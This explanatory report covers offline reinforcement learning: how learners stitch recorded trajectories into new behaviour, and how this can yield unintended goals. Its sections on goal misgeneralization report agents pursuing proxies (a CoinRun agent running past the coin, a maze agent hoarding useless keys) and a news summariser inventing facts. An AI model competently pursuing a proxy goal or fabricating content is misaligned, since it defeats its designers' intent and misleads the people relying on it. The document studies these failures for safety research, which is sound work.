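# Stitching Demonstrated Behaviours into New Ones, and the Risk of Unintended Goals

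## Learning from recorded behaviour, and how a learner can end up with the wrong goal

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour before it takes any actions itself. The recordings may come from people driving cars, doctors treating patients, or robots running earlier programs. Some systems can join the beginning of one recording to the end of another and reach a result that neither recording reached, which researchers call stitching. This is useful because nobody can record every task from every starting point. The safety concern is that a system that assembles new behaviour from old pieces might produce behaviour that serves a goal nobody chose. Assessing that risk requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and a working idea of what it means for a machine to have a goal.

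### States, actions and recordings

Reinforcement learning describes the world as a series of situations and choices. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the angles of a robot's joints and the position of the box in front of it. An action is what the system does next, and it leads to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. A policy is the rule that picks actions, written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. The designer supplies a reward function, which scores each step with a number. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, define a trajectory as the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the aim of learning as a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

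r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now, so other things being equal, the learner does better taking a short route than a long one.

In online learning, the system acts, observes the result, adjusts its policy and acts again. If its policy treats a locked door as open, it will try the handle, and the next update will reflect the error. Off-policy learning reuses old experience but usually collects new experience too. An offline learner gets no new experience until training is over. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that this makes learning harder, because the data don't show what would have happened if someone had taken a different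 action in a given state, and the learner cannot test a guess. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says people use offline learning where trial and error would be expensive, dangerous, slow or unethical. Hospitals, for example, would not let a half-trained policy practise on patients.

The simplest offline method is behavioural cloning: training a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. Its characteristic weakness is drift. One early mistake takes the policy into a state unlike any in the recordings, where nothing in its training makes the next action likely to be right, and more mistakes follow. Suppose that every recorded state comes with the correct action, and that the trained policy errs with probability ε on states like those. Levine and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, show that the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes over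 H steps grows with H²ε. If the learner can also collect correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows only with Hε. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, these terms are 10 and 0.1. Much of the incompetence of offline learners looks like drift, which can lead a system to very odd states even when no goal is involved.

Suppose a learner has records of two railway journeys, one from the harbour through Central Station to the airport, and the other from the university through Central Station to the museum. Neither passenger went from the harbour to the museum, but the learner can stitch that trip together by following the first passenger to Central Station and the second from there. Central Station is the waypoint, the state at which one fragment ends and the other begins. Levine and colleagues give a cooking example, in which a robot could learn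 to make a soup with onions and carrots from recordings of one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers.

One might think that stitching only matters when the recordings are poor, as a way to rescue the good parts of bad runs. That is one use of it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, a set of test tasks for offline learners, point out that it also applies when every recording is flawless. A robot arm with perfect recordings of moving a single object can join two of them and move two objects in one go, which no recording contains. They call this "goal stitching", and it is the kind that matters most here, because what changes is the end result and not just the efficiency of the route. (The exact definition of stitching needs the machinery by which learners pass value backwards from a goal.)

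### Goals as an input, and goals assigned afterwards

To get the harbour passenger to the museum, the policy needs the destination as an input as well as the current state. A policy that takes both is called goal-conditioned and is written π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s, given goal g. In the version that Park and colleagues study, a goal is another state, and the task is to reach any state in the data from any other in as few steps as possible. No one has to write a reward function for each task, because the learner is scored on whether it reached the goal.

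The recordings usually do not include the demonstrators' goals. The railway data, for example, would show where each passenger went but not why. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) models the data as the output of many demonstrators, each acting in some context h, which might be a personal goal, a spoken instruction or a particular user's habits. The dataset includes the states and actions but omits h.

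Hindsight relabelling fills the gap by treating whatever a trajectory reached as its intended goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known form, using the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm learns only that the shot failed, although it could also learn that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

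"Hindsight Experience Replay" tests its method on a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. An action flips one bit, the target is a random pattern, and every step scores −1 until the row matches the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so a learner that starts out acting at random will almost never reach the target or see any score except −1. The standard algorithm tested in the paper solved the task only up to n = 13. The paper's method stores each run twice, once with its real target and once with the pattern the run ended on, so at least half of the replayed runs contain a success. With this change, the same algorithm solved the task up to n = 50. It could reach patterns it had never seen as targets because it had learned how flipping works from thousands of runs that missed their targets.

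This learner gathered its own experience, but the same technique can be applied to a fixed dataset. Ghugare and colleagues describe the usual method for learning from recordings by imitation. The method picks a state and the action taken there from a trajectory, picks a random later state from the same trajectory, and trains the policy to produce that action when the later state is the goal. This is consistent with the recorded facts because, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes, the goal pursued during a run does not affect how the world responds to actions.

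Hindsight relabelling also turns accidents into goals. If the airport passenger falls asleep and the train carries him on to the depot, his journey becomes a good demonstration of how to reach the depot. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) states the general principle that any trajectory is a successful demonstration of the goals it achieved, whatever the original intention. A recording of a robot knocking over a vase therefore becomes a demonstration of how to knock over vases.

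Relabelling enables a system to bring about more outcomes, including some that nobody wanted, but this alone does not mean the system has bad goals. The depot skill does no harm as long as nobody asks for the depot and the policy responds correctly to the goal it receives. The designer's choices also affect what the system later does. One choice is what counts as a goal. In the robot tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues, which included pushing a box across a table, the goal was only the object's position, and the arm's final position did not matter. Park and colleagues use the entire state, so the goal also includes every incidental detail of a recording's final moment. Another choice is where the substitute goals come from. Drawing them at random from the whole dataset, rather than only from later in the same run, exposes the learner to new combinations of state and goal, but *Reachability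 Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) points out that most of these combinations are impossible because the data offer no way to get from the state to the goal.

### Capable behaviour in the wrong direction

A trained system can fail in an unfamiliar situation by losing its competence or by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition of the second kind of failure, which they call goal misgeneralization. It occurs when a system trained on a reward R, its intended objective, earns little of R after the environment changes because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward" R′. They call R′ the behavioural objective.

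Goal misgeneralization differs from a badly written reward, which gives the system a high score for behaviour that the designer dislikes. In goal misgeneralization, the reward may be exactly right, and the system scores badly on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between "goal misspecification", where the goal that a developer or user supplies is a poor stand-in for the intended one, and goal misgeneralization, where the model learns the wrong general lesson from its training.

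A correct reward can teach the wrong goal because two goals can call for identical behaviour during training, and then nothing in the training signal favours either of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to predict whether computer code is correct from labels that are never wrong. The model may learn to predict correctness, but it may equally learn to predict what the human engineer would say, and the two predictions differ only on code that would fool the engineer. Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for the problem: training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet. Which goal the system learns then depends mostly on which is easier to learn with its architecture and training algorithm,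 and proxies are often simpler than the real goal or offer more frequent feedback.

The best-known examples of agents learning the wrong goal are early results from video games, in which the agents learned by trial and error, without recordings.

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

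Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because most of the coins lay on the way. In one level the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the extra 3.63 percentage points came from better survival skills. I would not rule out a weak attraction to the coin, though, since Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it would have.

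In an ordinary level, an agent that heads for the end wall behaves the same as one that keeps moving right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable in a further experiment to tell the two apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. These agents have two trained parts, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates how good each state is. The critic gave its highest values to states beside the wall, and these values did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, which is fair as shorthand, but the wall test suggests that the agent had learned to move right rather than to reach a particular place.

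The keys-and-chests experiment shows a different way to learn a wrong goal. The agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open, and collecting them all was good policy. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour lowered its discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. Judging by its behaviour, the agent seemed to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than just as a means of opening chests.

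Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a system that plans using a learned model of the world and a separately learned estimate of reward. Improving the world model should reduce errors of incompetence, but if the reward estimate is biased, a better world model also lets the system pursue the wrong goal more competently. Later work, such as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), looks for training methods that discourage proxy goals.

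### When behaviour counts as having an objective

For any behaviour, even a random stumble, one can invent a reward function that the behaviour maximises, so the existence of such a function does not show that a machine is "pursuing" a goal. If it did, every failure would count as the pursuit of some strange goal.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ. The "agent" explanation is that a system pursuing some reward function produced it, and averaging over the candidate reward functions gives a probability p_agt(τ). The "device" explanation is that a fixed rule for reacting to the current observation produced it, and averaging over such rules gives p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ). In a test on a 20 by 20 grid, paths that led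 directly to the goal's old location were classified as agent-like with probability 0.9999, the same as paths to the real goal. For mostly random wandering, the probability was about 0.07. The researchers had scripted these paths to fit the categories, so the result checks the definition but is little evidence about trained networks. They also acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

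A rougher but more usable test is whether a system's behaviour competently brings about one outcome from many starting points. If it does, this report says that the system has an objective. One can check this by moving the start, blocking the usual route or relocating the supposed target. The permeable wall was another such check, and it distinguished between two descriptions that had fitted equally well. It also helps to compare the system with something that plainly lacks the objective, such as the crude CoinRun program. Having an objective in this sense is a matter of behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar definition, which depends on whether one can attribute a goal to the system's behaviour and does not require an inner representation of the goal or anything like desire.

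A learner that recombines recordings can go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse. In the earlier railway example, the learner starts at the harbour and its stated goal is the museum. If it gets there by changing at Central Station, stitching has worked, and the fact that no passenger took that route is not evidence that the learner has a new objective.

Failure means that the learner reaches no particular outcome reliably. It might ride back and forth, or stop at Central Station on one attempt and at the docks on the next. Small changes to the starting point produce unrelated results. Shah and colleagues produced both failure and a wrong goal in a single agent, which had learned its task by following an expert. It got stuck when they flipped its view of the world, but when they replaced the expert with a partner that did the task wrongly, it skilfully followed the partner and incurred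 penalties. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. In a comment under *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one of the researchers recalled testing whether a language model that summarised news would invent facts when summarising essays that had none. It sometimes did, but their overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", and they left the case out of the paper.

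A substituted goal is a goal that some demonstrations served, but which the learner pursues when told to do something else. For example, a learner told to go to the museum goes to the airport instead, whether it starts from the harbour, the university or a stop in between, and it finds another route if a platform is closed. To establish this, one needs repeated tests and a check that at least one recording in the data led to the airport. Accidental destinations count too. If the learner keeps going to the depot, where the sleeping passenger ended up, the depot is a substituted goal, because relabelling turned that one recording into a demonstration of how to get there.

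A composed objective is one that the joined behaviour consistently serves, although no single demonstration did. Suppose the harbour passenger entered by a side door and met a ticket barrier only on the way out, at the airport. The museum passenger met a barrier on the way in, at the university, and left by an open footbridge. Each passed one ticket check, but the stitched trip from the harbour to the museum passes none. Joining the trips produced this new outcome, but so far it is only a by-product of travelling to the museum. It would become evidence of an objective if the learner kept avoiding barriers when it started from other stations and after the railway had moved them. Even then, the learner could simply prefer short routes, since barriers take time. It would be stronger evidence if the learner took a barrier-free route that was slower or led away from the museum.

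## Joining fragments by passing value backwards

One way to stitch recordings is to start at the goal and work backwards. If a learner knows how good it is to be one stop from the museum, it can work out how good it is to be two stops away, then three, without ever seeing the whole trip. This is dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by storing and reusing the answers to shorter ones. In reinforcement learning, the stored answers are values. The value V(s) is the discounted reward that the learner expects to collect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the learner takes action a first. For a goal-conditioned learner, the values also depend on the goal, so the same station can have a high value for one destination and zero for another.

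### Two ways to learn a value

Monte Carlo learning looks at what happened in the rest of a recorded run and moves the value of each state towards the reward that actually followed it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning looks only one step ahead:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward for the step from Sₜ to Sₜ₊₁, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the TD error. It is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state.

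In the railway example, suppose arriving at the museum earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and all values starting at 0. The learner first replays the last step of the university passenger's trip, from Central Station to the museum. The trip ends there, so the TD error is 1 and the value of Central Station rises to 0.5. Next it replays the first step of the other passenger's trip, from the harbour to Central Station. That step earned no reward, but it led to a station whose value is now 0.5, so the error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the value of the harbour rises to 0.225. If the learner bases Central Station's value on the better of the two trains recorded there, further replays bring the values to 1 for Central Station and 0.9 for the harbour. If it averages over the two trains, further replays bring them to 0.5 and 0.45. Monte Carlo learning with a simple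 table of values never raises the harbour above 0, because the only recorded trip from the harbour ended at the airport.

This works only if the learner replays the airport passenger's trip with the museum as the goal, which happens only if the designer draws some goals from the whole dataset. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this choice in *GTRL*, a method for offline goal-reaching. When they trained only on goals from the same trajectory, which also removed the one-step TD targets, success fell by up to 60.6 percentage points on tasks with predictable transitions and by up to 20.1 points on tasks with random ones.

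### Three abilities with one name

Researchers use "stitching" loosely, and Ghugare and colleagues distinguish three abilities it can refer to. One is finding a good route that is rare in the data. If most passengers take a slow loop and only a few take a direct line, TD learning can assemble more examples of the direct route from pieces of other trips, so it learns the route from less data. Another is judging and repeatedly improving a policy that differs from the demonstrators'. This requires Q-learning, the kind of TD learning that values a state by its best action. SARSA, which averages over the demonstrators' actions, cannot do this.

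The remaining ability is connecting a state to a goal when no recording contains both. Both kinds of TD learning have it, as the harbour's values of 0.9 and 0.45 illustrate. Unlike with the other two abilities, more data from the same demonstrators would not help. If a million more passengers each travelled only from the harbour to the airport or only from the university to the museum, there would still be no recording from the harbour to the museum. Ghugare and colleagues call this ability combinatorial generalisation, and their definition starts from how the data was generated.

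### The averaged policy

Write β_h(a | s) for the policy of a demonstrator acting in the hidden context h. Now suppose that someone pools all the trajectories and trains a policy by behavioural cloning, with no goal as an input. The result is an average of the demonstrators:

β(a | s) = Σ_h β_h(a | s) p(h | s)

The weight p(h | s) is the probability that a trajectory passing through s came from context h. At Central Station, half the recorded passengers took the airport train and half the museum train, so β takes each with probability ½, wherever the trip began. β acts like a demonstrator who draws a new context at every step instead of keeping one for the whole trip.

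An older theorem, which Ghugare and colleagues build on, shows that β visits each state exactly as often as the demonstrators do between them. "How often" has a precise meaning here:

p₊(g | s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ pₜ(g | s)

where pₜ(g | s) is the probability of being in g exactly t steps after s. If a run stopped at each step with probability 1 − γ, then p₊(g | s) would be the probability that it stopped in g. One might expect that policies which visit the same states equally often also connect the same pairs of states, but they need not.

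Write P_β(s, g) for the probability of drawing state s and later goal g from the averaged policy, and P_train(s, g) for the probability of drawing them from one demonstrator's trajectory, averaged over demonstrators. Let f(s, g) be how well the trained policy π(a | s, g) does on that pair, for example its success rate. The definition of combinatorial generalisation is then the difference between test and training performance:

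Σ P_β(s, g) f(s, g) − Σ P_train(s, g) f(s, g)

A result near zero means the policy does about as well on the averaged policy's pairs as on the recorded ones. But a policy that never reaches anything also scores zero. The averaged policy's pairs include many that the demonstrators recorded, so a complete failure on the new pairs can look like a moderate drop.

### A pair that no recording contains

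Ghugare and colleagues use a five-state example to prove that the two distributions can differ. One demonstrator always goes 2→3→5 and the other always goes 1→3→4, with state 3 as the waypoint. Each demonstrator supplies half the data. A run that enters state 4 or 5 stays there.

The pair (2, 4) has probability 0 in training because one demonstrator starts at 2, the other reaches 4, and neither visits both.

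Under the averaged policy, a run starts at 2 half the time, and no run returns there, so p₊(2) = (1 − γ)/2. From 2 it always moves to 3, where it turns towards 4 with probability ½. It is therefore in state 4 with probability 0 after no steps or one step, and with probability ½ after two steps or more:

p₊(4 | 2) = (1 − γ)(γ²/2 + γ³/2 + …) = γ²/2

The probability of the pair is the product of the two:

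P_β(2, 4) = (1 − γ)/2 × γ²/2 = γ²(1 − γ)/4

At γ = 0.9 this is about 0.020. The last line of the derivation in the paper's appendix gives (1 − γ)²/4, which appears to be an error in summing the series. The proof still holds, because any value above zero is enough.

The same calculation for the other pairs shows where the probability comes from.

| Start and goal | In training | Under the averaged policy |
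|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 0.0405 | 0.02025 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0.02025 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.0405 | 0.02025 |
| 1 and 5 | 0 | 0.02025 |

Half of each recorded pair's probability moves to an unrecorded pair, but the total for each goal stays the same. TD learning handles the new pairs by passing value back from 4 to 3 to 2. Methods that copy actions from single runs are not guaranteed to handle them, and Decision Transformer, one of the best known of these methods, struggled with unseen pairs in the paper's experiments.

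Policies can also switch demonstrators once, twice or n times, instead of never or at every step. Ghugare and colleagues show that allowing another switch never reduces the set of goals a policy can reach from a given state, and may add to it. But β visits only states that the demonstrators visited, so stitching at exactly shared waypoints gives new routes only to states that a demonstrator reached. If such a learner competently heads for the wrong destination, that destination is therefore a substituted goal. A composed objective could still arise, but it would have to concern the route as a whole, like the trip that avoids every ticket barrier. Reaching a state that appears nowhere in the data requires further generalisation.

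### When trajectories share a waypoint, and when they don't

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) analyses when TD learning has an advantage over Monte Carlo learning in estimating values. In its main example, a shop tests 100 designs of a web page. Visitors either leave or click through to a checkout page that all the designs share, and few of those who click go on to buy. Monte Carlo learning estimates each design's value from its own visitors alone, and there may be only a few sales among them. TD learning multiplies the design's click rate by the sale rate at checkout, which it can estimate from visitors to all 100 designs.

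They prove that the gain depends on how much trajectories from different starting states share intermediate states. In a simulated process with five possible states at each of 120 stages, TD learning had a mean squared error about five times smaller than Monte Carlo learning. The improvement reached a factor of 100 for the difference in value between two starting states. The advantage disappears when trajectories don't meet. Pooling also assumes that checkout is the same for everyone. If one design advertises a discount that is missing at checkout, its visitors will buy less often than the rest, and the pooled estimate will be too high for them.

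Outside small, discrete worlds, two trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) compares an ant walking on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path seldom does. A robot's recordings are more like the fly's path, since two runs hardly ever produce exactly the same joint angles. Value then has to pass between similar states, and a neural network can make this happen by assigning similar values to similar inputs.

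Joining fragments this way works only some of the time. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes robot manipulation tasks where stitching should have worked in principle but did not.

In the paper's experiments, the learned values were often accurate near the data and carried across small gaps. The problem was in the separate step that turns values into actions, which failed to find the high-value actions.

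Baek, Park and colleagues (2025) join trajectories explicitly in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They use TD learning to build a map in which the distance between two states is the number of steps from one to the other. They then merge nearby states from different trajectories into single nodes and choose waypoints with a shortest-path search. On the task that depended most on stitching, their system scored 88.3, compared with 1.0 for the best earlier method.

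Long chains of fragments are hard for ordinary value passing too. In the stitching mazes of OGBench, each recording covers at most four cells, and a task may require joining up to eight recordings. Chowdhury and colleagues report average success rates over five such tasks of 9.2% for plain TD learning and 9.4% for plain Monte Carlo learning. Implicit Q-learning, a TD method that favours the best recorded actions, reached 21.3%. Contrastive reinforcement learning, a Monte Carlo method that learns to tell later states in the same run from randomly picked states, reached 16.4%. Chowdhury and colleagues' own method reached 35.2%.

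Chowdhury and colleagues note that each TD update carries value back only one step and inherits any error in the next state's value. A goal T steps away therefore needs on the order of T updates, and the errors build up. A shortcut is to multiply the value of getting from the start to a waypoint by the value of getting from the waypoint to the goal, which at best needs only about log T updates. Used alone, this shortcut gives values that would be correct only if the learner could choose the outcome of random events. In their example, a teleporter sends the learner with equal probability to a place one step from the goal or ten steps from it. With γ = 0.99, the shortcut values the start as if the goal were 2 steps away, but the correct value corresponds to 6.4 steps. More data does not remove the error. Their method keeps the shortcut but adds the one-step TD target, which averages over the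 possible outcomes.

The ranking of methods also changes from task to task. On a medium-sized maze with a simulated four-legged robot, *MSPR* (2026) lists 53% for contrastive reinforcement learning and 34% for implicit Q-learning. HIQL, which combines TD-style values with a second policy that picks waypoints, scored 93%. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that HIQL outperforms the paper's own planner on some stitching tasks, and suggests that passing value across fragments is the likely reason. These results don't show how much of HIQL's lead comes from the values and how much from the waypoints.

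### Moving boxes across a grid

Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested the link between TD learning and stitching in a small world where they could control which situations appeared in training. An agent moves around a square grid, picking up boxes and putting them down, and succeeds when every box is on a target. The agents learned online, from 500 million steps of their own experience, so the results apply only indirectly to offline learners.

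They distinguish two kinds of stitching. In exact stitching, training includes a trajectory from the start to some waypoint and another from that same waypoint to the goal. In generalized stitching, the two fragments do not share a waypoint, so the learner must bridge the gap between them. They also label a test closed if the agent can solve it entirely within the support of the training data, and open if a good solution is likely to pass through states outside that support.

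The Quarters task tests exact stitching on a 6 × 6 grid. In training, all the boxes start in one quarter of the board and must move to an adjacent quarter. In the test they must move to the diagonally opposite quarter, which the agent can do by making two familiar moves in a row. With one box, the TD method, a deep Q-network, was near perfect in both training and testing, while the two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the test than in training. The TD method's test performance fell as the number of boxes grew, to 0% with four boxes.

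The test is open, which helps explain the collapse. The safe solution is to move every box to an adjacent quarter before moving any of them on. If the agent carries one box ahead to the final quarter, the boxes end up spread over the board in an arrangement that never appeared in training. The researchers watched the agents and saw more failures of this kind as they added boxes. The success rate alone could not have shown this, because an agent that competently delivered all four boxes to the adjacent quarter, as in training, would also score 0%. That agent would be pursuing a substituted goal, whereas the observed behaviour looks more like plain failure, though the researchers did not set out to separate the two.

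The Few-to-Many task is closed and tests generalized stitching. Some boxes start on their targets during training, but none do in the test. Monte Carlo methods did well on this task. Contrastive reinforcement learning performed well at moving four boxes after training in which it had to move only three. The researchers compared TD and Monte Carlo forms of the same algorithms in a version with three boxes, one of them already in place during training. The TD deep Q-network did almost as well in the test as in training, and most of the other methods did slightly worse in the test. The Monte Carlo deep Q-network did badly, probably because it explored poorly.

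So TD learning is not necessary for stitching, at least on this task. The researchers think the networks stitch implicitly, through the way they represent similar states. Exploration may also contribute, because an agent that explores for itself may sometimes move all the boxes in training, and hindsight relabelling would turn that into direct practice for the test. This possibility is easier to rule out with fixed datasets.

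Larger networks helped both TD and Monte Carlo methods. When the researchers replaced a critic of two 256-unit layers with one of two blocks, each with four 1,024-unit layers, performance dropped less from training to test. Network size made more difference than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo learning. They tested this only on Few-to-Many, so it does not show whether a larger critic would help the four-box Quarters agent. A network built never to count a detour as shorter than the direct route did worse than an ordinary one, perhaps because distances on this grid are the same in both directions. The abstract of a later version, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, softens the main conclusion slightly, saying that Monte Carlo methods "often" stitch and that TD learning's small advantage narrows as networks grow.

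### The update works for any goal

The TD update does not depend on what anyone wanted. The reward is whatever number the designer or the dataset attaches to a step, and the goal is whatever state the training procedure draws. In the railway example, suppose the goal is the depot where the sleeping passenger ended up, the reward for arriving there is 1, and γ = 0.9. Passing value backwards then gives the airport a value of 1, Central Station 0.9 and the university 0.81. The learner now has a route from the university to the depot. Nobody ever made that journey, and the route is available only because a passenger on another line reached the depot by accident.

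If a mistaken reward label gives the learner a reward at the depot on every trip, the same calculation leads it there from every connected station. Better stitching would then make the mistake more consistent, since the learner could head for the depot from more starting points.

Errors in the values spread in the same way. Suppose a learner wrongly assigns a high value to crossing the tracks at Central Station, which no passenger ever did. If it considers every possible action, it will pass that value back to the harbour and the university, and will travel to Central Station to cross. The learner cannot correct the error by trying the crossing during offline training, which is why methods such as implicit Q-learning learn values only from recorded actions. To an observer, the learner could seem to be pursuing a strange goal, although the reward it expects at the station does not exist.

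Value passing can also produce a composed objective. Suppose the designer subtracts a little reward at each ticket barrier. The learner will combine the barrier-free halves of the two trips, and with enough data it will also avoid barriers on trips from other stations. No demonstration served that objective, but anyone could have found it by reading the reward function.

Discounting favours short routes, which is easier to overlook. If 99 recorded workers walk around a warehouse's loading yard and one cuts across it, a learner that values each state by its best recorded action will favour the shortcut, however rare it is. If the 99 went around to avoid the forklifts, and the reward doesn't account for forklifts, the learner has no incentive to do the same.

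## Joining fragments with supervised learning

Passing values backwards is often unstable when the learner cannot check its estimates by acting, so many researchers prefer to train a policy like an image classifier, on inputs paired with correct answers. For recorded behaviour, the input is a state and a goal, and the correct answer is the action the demonstrator took. Because this kind of learner has no values to pass back through Central Station, whether it can get from the harbour to the museum depends on how its network generalises to a case that training did not cover.

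### Copying actions and labelling them with outcomes

Outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning copies recorded actions and treats something that happened later in the trajectory as the goal. The outcome can be a state that the run reached or the total reward that it went on to collect. The version with states uses hindsight relabelling: for a state s and its recorded action a, the goal g is a random later state from the same trajectory. The learner adjusts the policy to reduce this loss, averaged over many such examples:

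L = −log π(a | s, g)

The loss is 0 if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 1, about 0.7 if the probability is ½, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. The loss does not depend on whether a was a sensible way to reach g, so if the demonstrator wandered before arriving, the wandering counts as correct too.

Researchers have most often tested two systems of this kind, RvS and Decision Transformer. RvS is an ordinary fully connected network that sees only the current state and the goal. Decision Transformer uses the architecture behind language models and also reads a short history of earlier states and actions. Its original version took a return as its goal, the sum of rewards from the current step to the end of the run, so a user could ask for a high return and get the kind of actions that had preceded one. Ghugare and colleagues replaced the return with a goal state. They note that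 the original Decision Transformer paper included experiments that seemed to show stitching, and that RvS could beat TD methods on standard tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless calls difficulty with stitching the central limitation of Decision Transformer.

### Why unlimited data gives no guarantee

In the railway data, the passenger from the harbour went on to Central Station and the airport, so the loss has terms for the harbour paired with each of those goals, but none for the harbour paired with the museum. Two networks with exactly the same loss could therefore output different actions for that missing pair, such as boarding the train and staying on the platform. More journeys by the same passengers would not add the missing term. The usual guarantees of supervised learning do not apply here, because they cover new examples from the training distribution, and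 combinatorial generalisation, as defined earlier, concerns a different distribution.

Goal misgeneralization arises from the same kind of gap. The network might learn a rule that uses only part of its input, and in some small experiments Decision Transformer ignored the state or the goal. But a learner can still succeed without a guarantee. A network that happened to represent the museum as a place beyond Central Station would choose the right train, so we need experiments to find out whether a learner succeeds.

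### Mazes that needed stitching, and mazes that didn't

For years, the usual test of stitching was a set of mazes in D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test's start and goal pairs already occurred together in the training data, so a learner could score well without stitching. The recorded agent's direction also depended mostly on its position. In the top corridor of the smallest maze, it always moved right, so a policy could often pick the correct action there without using the goal.

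They collected new data in the same mazes, using a rolling ball and a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Each demonstrator travelled between random points in its own region, which overlapped only slightly with the others. In the top corridor, the data now included movement in both directions. In the test, the learner had to go from one demonstrator's region to another's.

Decision Transformer and RvS both performed poorly on these unseen pairs. The researchers then gave Decision Transformer 10 million recorded steps in the ball mazes, ten times as many as before, and its success rate hardly changed. Adding layers made no difference either. These models were small by current standards, with three layers in the basic version, so the result is weak evidence about networks thousands of times larger. The failure of extra data to help fits the argument about missing pairs, since the new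 recordings came from the same separated regions.

### Giving an action a goal from another trajectory

If the problem is that some pairs never occur in training, one remedy is to manufacture them. Ghugare and colleagues call their method temporal data augmentation. Before training, it sorts all the recorded states into clusters of nearby states, 20 of them for the smallest maze and 80 for the largest. During training it draws a state, an action and a later goal as usual. Half the time, it then changes the goal:

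1. It looks up the cluster that contains the original goal.
2. It picks a random state from that cluster as a waypoint. The waypoint may belong to a different trajectory.
3. It picks a later state from the waypoint's trajectory and makes this the new goal.

Suppose the learner samples the harbour as the state, boarding the train as the action, and Central Station as the goal. The cluster around Central Station also contains the moment when the university passenger was there, before going on to the museum. The new example trains the policy to board the train at the harbour when the goal is the museum, so the loss now includes the pair of harbour and museum that was missing.

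The method improved both systems on five of the six mazes. It also improved RvS on all four image-based tasks and Decision Transformer on three of them. The largest improvement was a factor of 2.5. In one image-based task, two demonstrators each collected a different key. At test time, the researchers asked for the reward for collecting both keys, which was not earned in any recording. This is goal stitching, and they intended it, since they asked for that reward.

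Ghugare and colleagues prove that one application of the method approximates a policy that switches demonstrators once. The proof assumes that nearby states are about equally easy to reach from any given state and action. One switch is not enough in the stitching mazes of OGBench, where a journey can need several.

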